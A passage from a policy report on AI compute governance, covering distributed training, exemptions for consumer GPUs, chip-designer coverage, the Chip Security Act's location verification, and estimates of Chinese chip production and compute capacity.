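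Techniques for training on scattered chips still raise the coverage a regime needs, because one developer could use more of the ungoverned chips without moving them. The loss of efficiency partly offsets this. With a sixfold efficiency penalty, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take the equivalent of 960,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 160,000. That is 4.8 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 instead of 0.8 per cent, and more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

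An open project would also be easy for a government to notice. Pluralis had to advertise for participants, and it ran a central service that decided which machines could join, so a government that wanted to restrict the project would know which company to approach. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain.

Large companies might use similar techniques, but to get enough power for their training runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects from training runs that a large cloud company spreads over several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use about 830 megawatts, three times the power that H100s would need for a run the size of Grok 4's. Regulators could find such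 sites as easily as any other large data centre, but they would have to add up the compute used across all of them to know whether the run had passed a compute limit.

A treaty would have more difficulty with a set of clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett counts distributed training among the main ways someone could train a dangerous model outside a limit on compute. He suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. A lower threshold would make the regime more intrusive by subjecting many more owners to inspection. He also accepts that a capable adversary might defeat the traffic checks.

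### Should consumer GPUs be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie think an international regime could probably exempt consumer GPUs, as long as governments made reasonable efforts to limit their usefulness in large clusters and prevent stockpiling. One of their reasons is that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably soon notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale. The bigger the share of the world's supply it bought, the more obvious its purchases would be. Inspectors could also ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Major companies already avoid gaming cards, despite their low price, for legal and practical reasons.

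They also argue that requiring a mechanism in new cards would burden millions of buyers while doing little to hinder the few who are dangerous. Criminals or terrorists who need only a small amount of computing power could use the cards already in people's homes, which governments could not practically recall. As a cheaper alternative, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on features such as fast networking, which most gamers do not need. Ordinary cards would then become harder to use in clusters, but people with legitimate uses for the features could still buy them.

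IAPS also recommended keeping the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, because chip designers could work around every precise technical definition proposed so far. But it wanted the United States to monitor where gaming cards go, refuse exceptions to companies on its restricted lists, and stop exempting any future card that proves highly suitable for large AI workloads. A new generation of cards with faster links could therefore lose the exemption.

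The case for exempting gaming cards is strong for frontier training, which would take hundreds of thousands of them, but much weaker for running or fine-tuning an existing model. The largest open models have weights of about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 32 RTX 5090s costing about $64,000 at the launch price. Six B200s could hold the same model for about $220,000. The gaming cards would probably be slower, but that might not matter to someone running the model for a small group.

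Fine-tuning also takes far less compute than training from scratch. After training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned it into a chat model on another 14.8 billion, 1.3 per cent as many. By the same rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Thirty RTX 5090 gaming cards could do this in about a month at 40 per cent utilisation, and no intelligence agency would notice a purchase that small.

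Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that malicious actors could fine-tune and run models on consumer chips, but they expect governed chips to prevent those actors from obtaining the weights of powerful models. This protection fails when developers publish the weights. Ending the exemption after that would not stop people who already own gaming cards from using the model.

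## How could every chip designer be bound by the same rules?

Based on recent sales, a rule on new chips that bound only Nvidia could cover a little more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one that bound all American designers could cover about 95 per cent. Writing a rule that binds all of them is hard because Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres and may never sell or export them, so a rule that applies only at sale or export could miss those chips.

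### What each designer supplies

Epoch AI attributes over 60 per cent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 to Nvidia. Google's holdings of its own TPUs were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, or nearly 20 per cent of the total. Amazon's two to three million Trainium2 chips, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, add another 7 to 10 per cent. Most of the rest came from AMD and Huawei. Huawei's share can't have been much more than the 5 per cent or so of capacity that Chinese companies owned.

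| Designers bound | Most the rule could cover | Capacity outside, of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 60% | up to 8 million |
| Nvidia and Google | about 80% | about 4 million |
| All American designers | about 95% | about 1 million |

Even the last row leaves enough ungoverned computing power for six training runs the size of Grok 4. Legacy chips would also keep coverage below these percentages for years. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100e, ungoverned capacity after three years would be about 137 million H100e if only Nvidia were bound, 79 million if Google were bound too, and 35 million if all American designers were.

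Shares can shift quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. The number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, because Google was moving to more powerful models. Over a full year, though, TPU shipments grew no faster than the market, so Google's share may not have risen.

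Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but Epoch AI leaves their chips out of its figures because the two companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Smaller firms such as Cerebras sell AI chips too. Adding these companies would not change the table much today, but a rule that listed companies by name would need frequent updating, and a designer could grow large before regulators added it.

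### Chips that nobody sells or exports

Nvidia and AMD mostly sell their chips to other companies, so a duty at the point of sale would cover nearly all of those chips. Google installs its TPUs in its own buildings and rents out time on them, so it can profit from them without selling any. Amazon does much the same with Trainium. Together, TPUs and Trainium2 made up more than a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

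An export rule has a different gap because it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. When a TPU goes from a factory in Taiwan to a Google data centre in Iowa, it is imported, not exported. If Google sent the same chip to its data centre in Finland, an export rule could apply even though Google still owned the chip.

Lawmakers could close both gaps by making the duty apply when a chip is manufactured or first used. A company would then have to show that a chip had a working mechanism before switching the chip on, whether it had bought or designed it. That would be a much larger step for the United States than an export rule, because it would regulate American companies' equipment at home.

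### What the Chip Security Act would require

The rule closest to becoming law is an export rule. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a full version of the Chip Security Act that its Republican sponsor in the House of Representatives offered in June. It applies to chips and computers in certain US export-control categories, chiefly one called 3A090, and to functionally equivalent products. It exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres, including gaming cards, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches.

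A covered chip must have a "chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Secretary adds.

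Despite its name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Owners could comply by having their sites audited periodically. A company headquartered in the United States could certify that all its chips were still under its secure control, which would suit Google's and Amazon's data centres abroad. Location verification by timed signals would also qualify, and the Commerce Department could accept other methods or set different requirements for different regions and companies. A chip that only auditors check would comply with the act without becoming a governed chip, because nothing in the chip reports or limits its use.

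The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Location verification would therefore have to rely on features chips already have. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting.

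Commerce would have 210 days after the act became law to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to put the requirement into force. If the act became law in December 2026, chips exported during most of 2027 could still lack a mechanism. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them.

These deadlines have become longer. The act introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written that July, extended this to a year. Another requirement was weakened later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, under which the final regulations would include a duty to tell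 Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm a chip's location. The June amendment makes including this duty optional.

The amendment explicitly exempts chips inside the United States. It adds no new duty for chips already abroad while they stay with the same user, but its requirements would apply if they were later re-exported or transferred. US export law counts a change of end user within one foreign country as a transfer, so a Malaysian company that resold its old H100s to another company in Malaysia would have to comply. The amendment also lets Commerce verify the location and ownership of chips already abroad and keep a record of them. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a future treaty.

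Judging by where AI chips have gone since 2022, an act of this kind could have covered only the roughly 18 per cent of the world's capacity outside the United States and China, plus any legal exports to China. That is much less than the 95 per cent that American designers supply. The act could still catch smugglers, who mostly move chips through the countries where it would apply.

The coverage problem is part of the test for waiving the act's requirements. Commerce could suspend them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to show that its existing powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative case for the waiver.

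By early December 2026 the act had not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the act in the final bill. Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the act and two related measures, but Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the bill. Lawmakers had circulated revised wording in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so details of the June amendment may have changed.

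### Is location verification feasible, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

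Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the act, but Nvidia's decision to require its foreign neocloud customers to use tracking software makes it more believable. The association has a stronger point when it calls location checks "untested", because nobody has shown that they would hold up across millions of chips against owners trying to defeat them.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the methods in September 2026. It concluded that timed signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. One server can check many chips from a distance, whereas audits require people to travel to each site.

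Earlier estimates suggest the cost could be low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research from IAPS that put the firmware update at possibly less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers near major data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million exported chips, that would be at most $12.50 a chip, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate does not include making old chips more resistant to tampering, which would probably cost far more.

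Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. IAPS thought a firmware approach might take as little as six months, since the necessary identity keys are already in Nvidia's processors. Both estimates can be right, because the longer one is for new hardware, which the June amendment does not require for location checks.

Data centres cut off from the internet for security could not use timed signals, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, points out that the audit option would accommodate them. Rehman objects that the act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for the inspectors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that a tracking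 function under the original bill might give attackers a way in. In response, the June amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

### How a performance threshold defines a covered chip

A rule for every designer needs a definition of an AI chip that doesn't depend on who made it. The US export category 3A090 uses a score called total processing performance:

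total processing performance = peak trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Since October 2023 the category has covered any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers some weaker data-centre chips with a high enough performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and reconnect them in the server.

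Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to fall just outside the category. The original definition, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it combined high performance with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had much the same peak speed for AI work as the A100 and H100 but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department then removed the link speed from the definition and added performance density. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, performed 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density.

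The threshold made the H20 less useful for training. Each chip counts as only 0.15 H100e, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a million of them. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, so it runs trained models well. A single score for arithmetic performance therefore works better for a rule about training than for a rule about all AI use.

A governance rule would create a similar incentive if buyers disliked the mechanism enough to accept a slower chip without it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more designers and cheaper products. They could also add limits on memory and links, although each new limit is another number for designers to work around. Under the amendment's clause on functionally equivalent products, Commerce could include a chip that narrowly misses the limits, but a designer may then not know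 in advance whether its chip will count.

A related bill, since named the AI Overwatch Act, would set two performance thresholds. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), exporters would need a licence above the lower threshold and could not sell to countries of concern at all above the higher one. Hardware rules could use thresholds in the same way, with simple location checks for mid-range chips and stronger mechanisms for those most useful in frontier training.

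### Four places to impose the duty

A government could place the duty on the company that designs a chip, the foundry that makes it, the supplier of its memory or the operator of the data centre where it runs. These options differ greatly in how many firms they would bind and what gaps in coverage they would leave.

| Who has the duty | Firms that must comply | Main chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Four for about 95% of capacity, plus smaller designers | Chips by designers in other states; legacy chips |
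| Foundry | One for nearly all leading-edge AI chips | Chips from foundries outside the rule; legacy chips |
| Memory supplier | Three for nearly all high-bandwidth memory | Gaming cards; chips without this memory; legacy chips |
| Data-centre operator | Five for 71% of capacity; an unknown number for the rest | Hidden sites; operators in states outside the rule |

Only the designer can build a mechanism into the chip and sign the firmware that controls it, so the designer has to do most of the technical work, whoever has the legal duty. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American companies, so Congress could bind them without a treaty.

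Foundries are a good place to check that designers have complied. TSMC could refuse to make any chip above a threshold unless the designer held a certificate for its mechanism. This rule would cover Google's and Amazon's chips before either company installed them, and a new designer's chips from its first order. US export rules already use foundries in a similar way. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under category 3A090 unless, for example, an approved designer vouches that it does not.

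But customers can deceive a foundry. In 2024 researchers found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei processor, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC is also in Taiwan, so imposing a duty on it would depend on Taiwan's cooperation or American pressure. The Chip Security Act avoids the issue by exempting companies that make chips but do not design them.

Most data-centre AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They could agree to supply only certified designers, but they have no practical way to test what is in a customer's processor. Their sales records may be more useful. An H100 uses five stacks, so a company that bought five million stacks but declared only half a million such chips, enough to use 2.5 million, would need to explain the difference. Gaming cards use another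 kind of memory, and some designs, including those of Cerebras, keep their working data on the processor, so neither would show up in these records.

Of the four, only operators can account for chips that are already running, including those that Google and Amazon never sold. Rules could require operators to register each large cluster, keep its mechanisms working and let inspectors in. But a compute rule is meant to restrain operators, so their own reports are weaker evidence than a signed record from a chip. Regulators would also have to find many owners beyond the five largest, some of them abroad and some deliberately hidden.

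For new chips, a duty on designers with a check at TSMC would involve the fewest companies and leave the fewest gaps. It would not cover legacy chips, which only a duty on operators could reach. None of the four duties would cover Chinese-made chips unless China imposed them too.

### A shared design for smaller companies

Nvidia can spread the cost of a new security feature over millions of chips, but a small designer cannot. A mechanism that cost $20 million to design and test would add $20 to each chip for a company that sold a million, and $2,000 for one that sold 10,000. A rule with no help for small companies could therefore strengthen the largest ones, or lead lawmakers to exempt small designers and create a new gap in coverage.

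Open designs could reduce the cost of complying. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan in 2019, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. Each is a freely available design for a root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds a chip's identity key, checks its firmware at start-up and signs statements about what the chip is running. Caliptra is designed for use inside larger processors, including AI chips. A small chip designer could use one of these designs instead of developing its own, and a regulator could test one design thoroughly instead of a different one from every company.

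Location verification needs little more than a protected key and a fast signed reply, so a shared root of trust would provide most of what it needs. Usage metering and operating licences would need extra circuits to count the chip's work or stop the chip. Each designer would also have to connect the shared circuit correctly to its own processor, because an owner could ignore even a perfectly secure root of trust if the chip could run without it.

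If every company used the same circuit, one flaw could let owners defeat the mechanism on every brand of chip, and firmware updates cannot repair fixed circuitry. Publishing the design gives more experts a chance to find flaws before production. But it does not prove that finished chips match the design, so inspectors would still have to examine the silicon in chips sampled from the factory.

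## How much computing power do Chinese-made chips supply?

Chinese-made chips supplied a little under 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. Even a rule that bound every American chip designer would not cover them. They make up a much larger share of the chips sold in China, but they are much slower than Nvidia's leading chips.

### Who sells AI chips in China

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34 per cent), down 44 per cent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 (28 per cent), up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

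Two other well-known numbers seem to contradict these. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share in China had dropped to zero. TrendForce, another research firm, expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2026.

Huang seems to have meant new, official sales of data-centre chips. The United States had licensed exports of the H200 to China, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. It blamed falling GPU shipments on the limited supply of products eligible for sale in mainland China, which suggests at least some of the 678,000 were weaker chips that Nvidia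 could sell legally.

TrendForce's forecast is for high-end chips only, over the whole of 2026. As recently as December 2025, the firm expected a Chinese share of about 50 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. To supply 90 per cent of a market the size of 2025's, about 4 million chips, Chinese makers would have to raise output 2.2-fold in a year, which the article presents as doubtful. They could still reach 90 per cent if the loss of foreign chips shrank the high-end market.

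Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September 2026 that its Ascend AI chips had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to data Huawei had collected, though he added that such data was hard to get. His remarks appear in a company announcement carried by Vietnam Investment Review, *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026).

### From units to computing capacity

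Huawei's main AI chips in 2026 are the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and two versions of the new Ascend 950. The 950PR is for the first stage of running a model, when the model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is for training models and generating text. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend chips.

| Chip | Computing speed (H100e) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
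| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2.5 | 8 TB/s |

The new Ascend 950 chips are slower at arithmetic than the 910C, which they follow, mainly because Huawei made them smaller. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI rates the 910C by its 16-bit speed because that chip has no built-in support for the 8-bit number format.

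The H100 and H200 are both twice as fast as the 950PR at arithmetic, and even the H100 has twice its memory bandwidth, so the specifications don't support Tom's Hardware's ranking of the 950PR between the two. The 950PR's advantage over the H100 is that it can work directly with 4-bit numbers. But Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950PR at 4 bits, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027.

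Epoch AI's median estimates for the whole of 2026 show what this does to market share:

- **Huawei:** 1.5 million chips × 0.59 H100e on average = 880,000 H100e
- **Nvidia:** 5.9 million chips × 3.9 H100e on average = 23 million H100e

Huawei therefore makes about a fifth of the two companies' chips but supplies less than 4 per cent of their combined computing capacity. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, its computing capacity could reach 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

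Unit counts overstate the computing power of the smaller Chinese makers' chips even more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's count of China's chips, rates T-Head's chips at about 0.15 H100e on average, Kunlunxin's at 0.13, Hygon's at 0.17 and Cambricon's at 0.26. IDC's market-share figures imply that the four companies shipped about 380,000 chips in the first half of 2026. At those ratings, the chips would supply only 67,000 H100e in total, though newer models may be faster.

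Nvidia's 34 per cent is nearly impossible to convert into H100e without knowing which products it includes. The 678,000 chips would come to about 100,000 H100e, well below Huawei's total, if they had all been as slow as the H20, and 1.7 million if they had all been smuggled B300s.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of Huawei's output. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, cites the institute's forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. At 2.5 H100e per B300, Huawei's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's median. IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips shipped by June fits Epoch AI's estimate better. If those chips were all 950s or 910Cs, they already came to between 290,000 and 430,000 H100e.

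### China's total compute

Chinese-made chips are only one of four sources of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Zakaria estimated each source separately, with 90 per cent ranges:

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented or run abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
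| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. Legal imports are mostly chips that Nvidia designed for China, including about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, which understates their value for running models.

The last source is the least certain, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria started from known projects, such as a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied their total to allow for undiscovered ones. He thinks the distance from China probably rules out large-scale training on these chips. That seems doubtful, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other rather than with the developer. A Chinese law that keeps users' data in the country could be a bigger obstacle.

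Without the compute abroad, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, based on customs data, that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria took his figures for Huawei and most legal imports from Epoch AI's sales data.

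Official Chinese figures are a little lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data presented at a government-backed conference showing that China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second, measured here at 16-bit precision. IDC projected that capacity would reach the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s by the end of 2025 and 2.8 million by 2028. It is unclear to what extent these figures include smuggled chips.

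ChinaTalk also tried to work out the total from the other direction. In a companion article with the same main title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services need. He did this without seeing Zakaria's result:

1. Running chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other models takes 237,000 H100e working constantly.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
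3. Training needs another 128,000 H100e or so, which makes roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The match with Zakaria's 2.8 million proves little, because Corvino's figure depends on his assumption that 20 per cent of the chips are in use. He had little evidence for that share, and his estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent or 1.9 million at 30 per cent. He also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 in the last step already includes chips waiting for work. Averaged over a year, his training estimate comes to about 34,000 H100e running at any moment. Adding the 237,000 for running models and dividing by 20 per cent gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half his published figure.

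### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images can help check what Huawei has installed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to examine the company's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They measured the rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. They left out one zone that had too little cooling for modern AI servers.

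Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of them were running by August 2026, judging by signs such as moving fans and water vapour above a cooling tower. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building held from Huawei's sales at the time it opened, allowing four months for installation. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total.

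That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The images can't show which chips are inside, and the 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The power estimate has more support, because Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

At 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger would need about six months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will bring the campus to 104,000 H100e around the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028. Huawei's sister campus in Wuhu could have 151,000 by December 2027, according to Xataka. Even at those sizes, neither campus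 would have the 160,000 H100e needed to finish such a run in 90 days.

Huawei cannot easily get more chips, but electricity does not hold these sites back. China has plenty of it, and Huawei can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more power.

### What limits production

A processor's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on it. The most advanced factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light, but export controls keep the necessary machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until at least 2030.

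Yield, the share of chips that work, is also a problem. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same rate of defects, the yield would be about 35 per cent for one of the 950's pieces of silicon, 18 per cent for one of the 910C's and 12 per cent for a piece of 800 square millimetres. The higher yield of smaller pieces probably explains why Huawei accepted a slower chip in the 950. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes.

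Memory is the tightest limit in the short term. Chinese firms stockpiled around 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has only begun to make its own. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 therefore depends on four separate supplies:

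| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 950DT | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors. Huawei also relied on foreign foundries for its earlier chips, and in 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers for them through another company. Feith warns that gaps in US rules may still let other Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung.

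### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. It also estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has high-bandwidth memory from Chinese suppliers alone. That is about 1 per cent of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times as much memory as it got at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make 11 million H100e.

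The lower forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei plans no more of these chips after the 950PR, but it could change its plans if memory stayed scarce. The 1 per cent figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess. In the same forecast, Huawei's output in 2028 is 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth.

The memory shortage should ease after that. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. By then the main obstacle would be the chips' speed. Huawei plans to make them faster by stacking layers of processing circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Nvidia expects to use a similar technique in 2028.

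Huawei's chips are in demand. DeepSeek reportedly plans to order them for a one-gigawatt data centre, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's present ratio of computing capacity to power, the data centre would hold up to 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

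Running a trained model on Chinese chips is now routine. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software adapted to Ascend chips, and two large Chinese cloud companies offered it within hours. This does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

Training has proved harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use.

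More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. That many chips could in principle support such a training run. If they were as fast as the 910C, they would complete about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. But the claim comes from the company itself, and the model may have taken far less compute.

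In September, Xu described training tests on Huawei's 950DT as "pretty good" and said that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year. He expects much of China's model training to use the chip from 2027. Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If these were all 950DTs, the cluster would supply about 128,000 H100e and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under four months. It would use four-fifths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the full cluster is unlikely to be running yet.

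Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, any of which can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's new system joins 8,192, but data going between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how much this congestion slows training.

### Exports

Very few Chinese-made AI chips leave China. Huawei has put off selling its AI systems worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Xu said the company was supplying limited quantities to several countries with strong demand, but did not name them. Exports could rise if production grew faster than Chinese demand, but Epoch AI's forecasts for memory make that unlikely before 2028.

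### How many chips a frontier run would take

China already makes enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's, if one developer could gather them. The next table compares each run with the 880,000 H100e that Huawei probably made in 2026. It assumes, as before, 90 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training run | Ascend 910Cs needed | Ascend 950DTs needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
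|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 210,000 | 320,000 | 18% |
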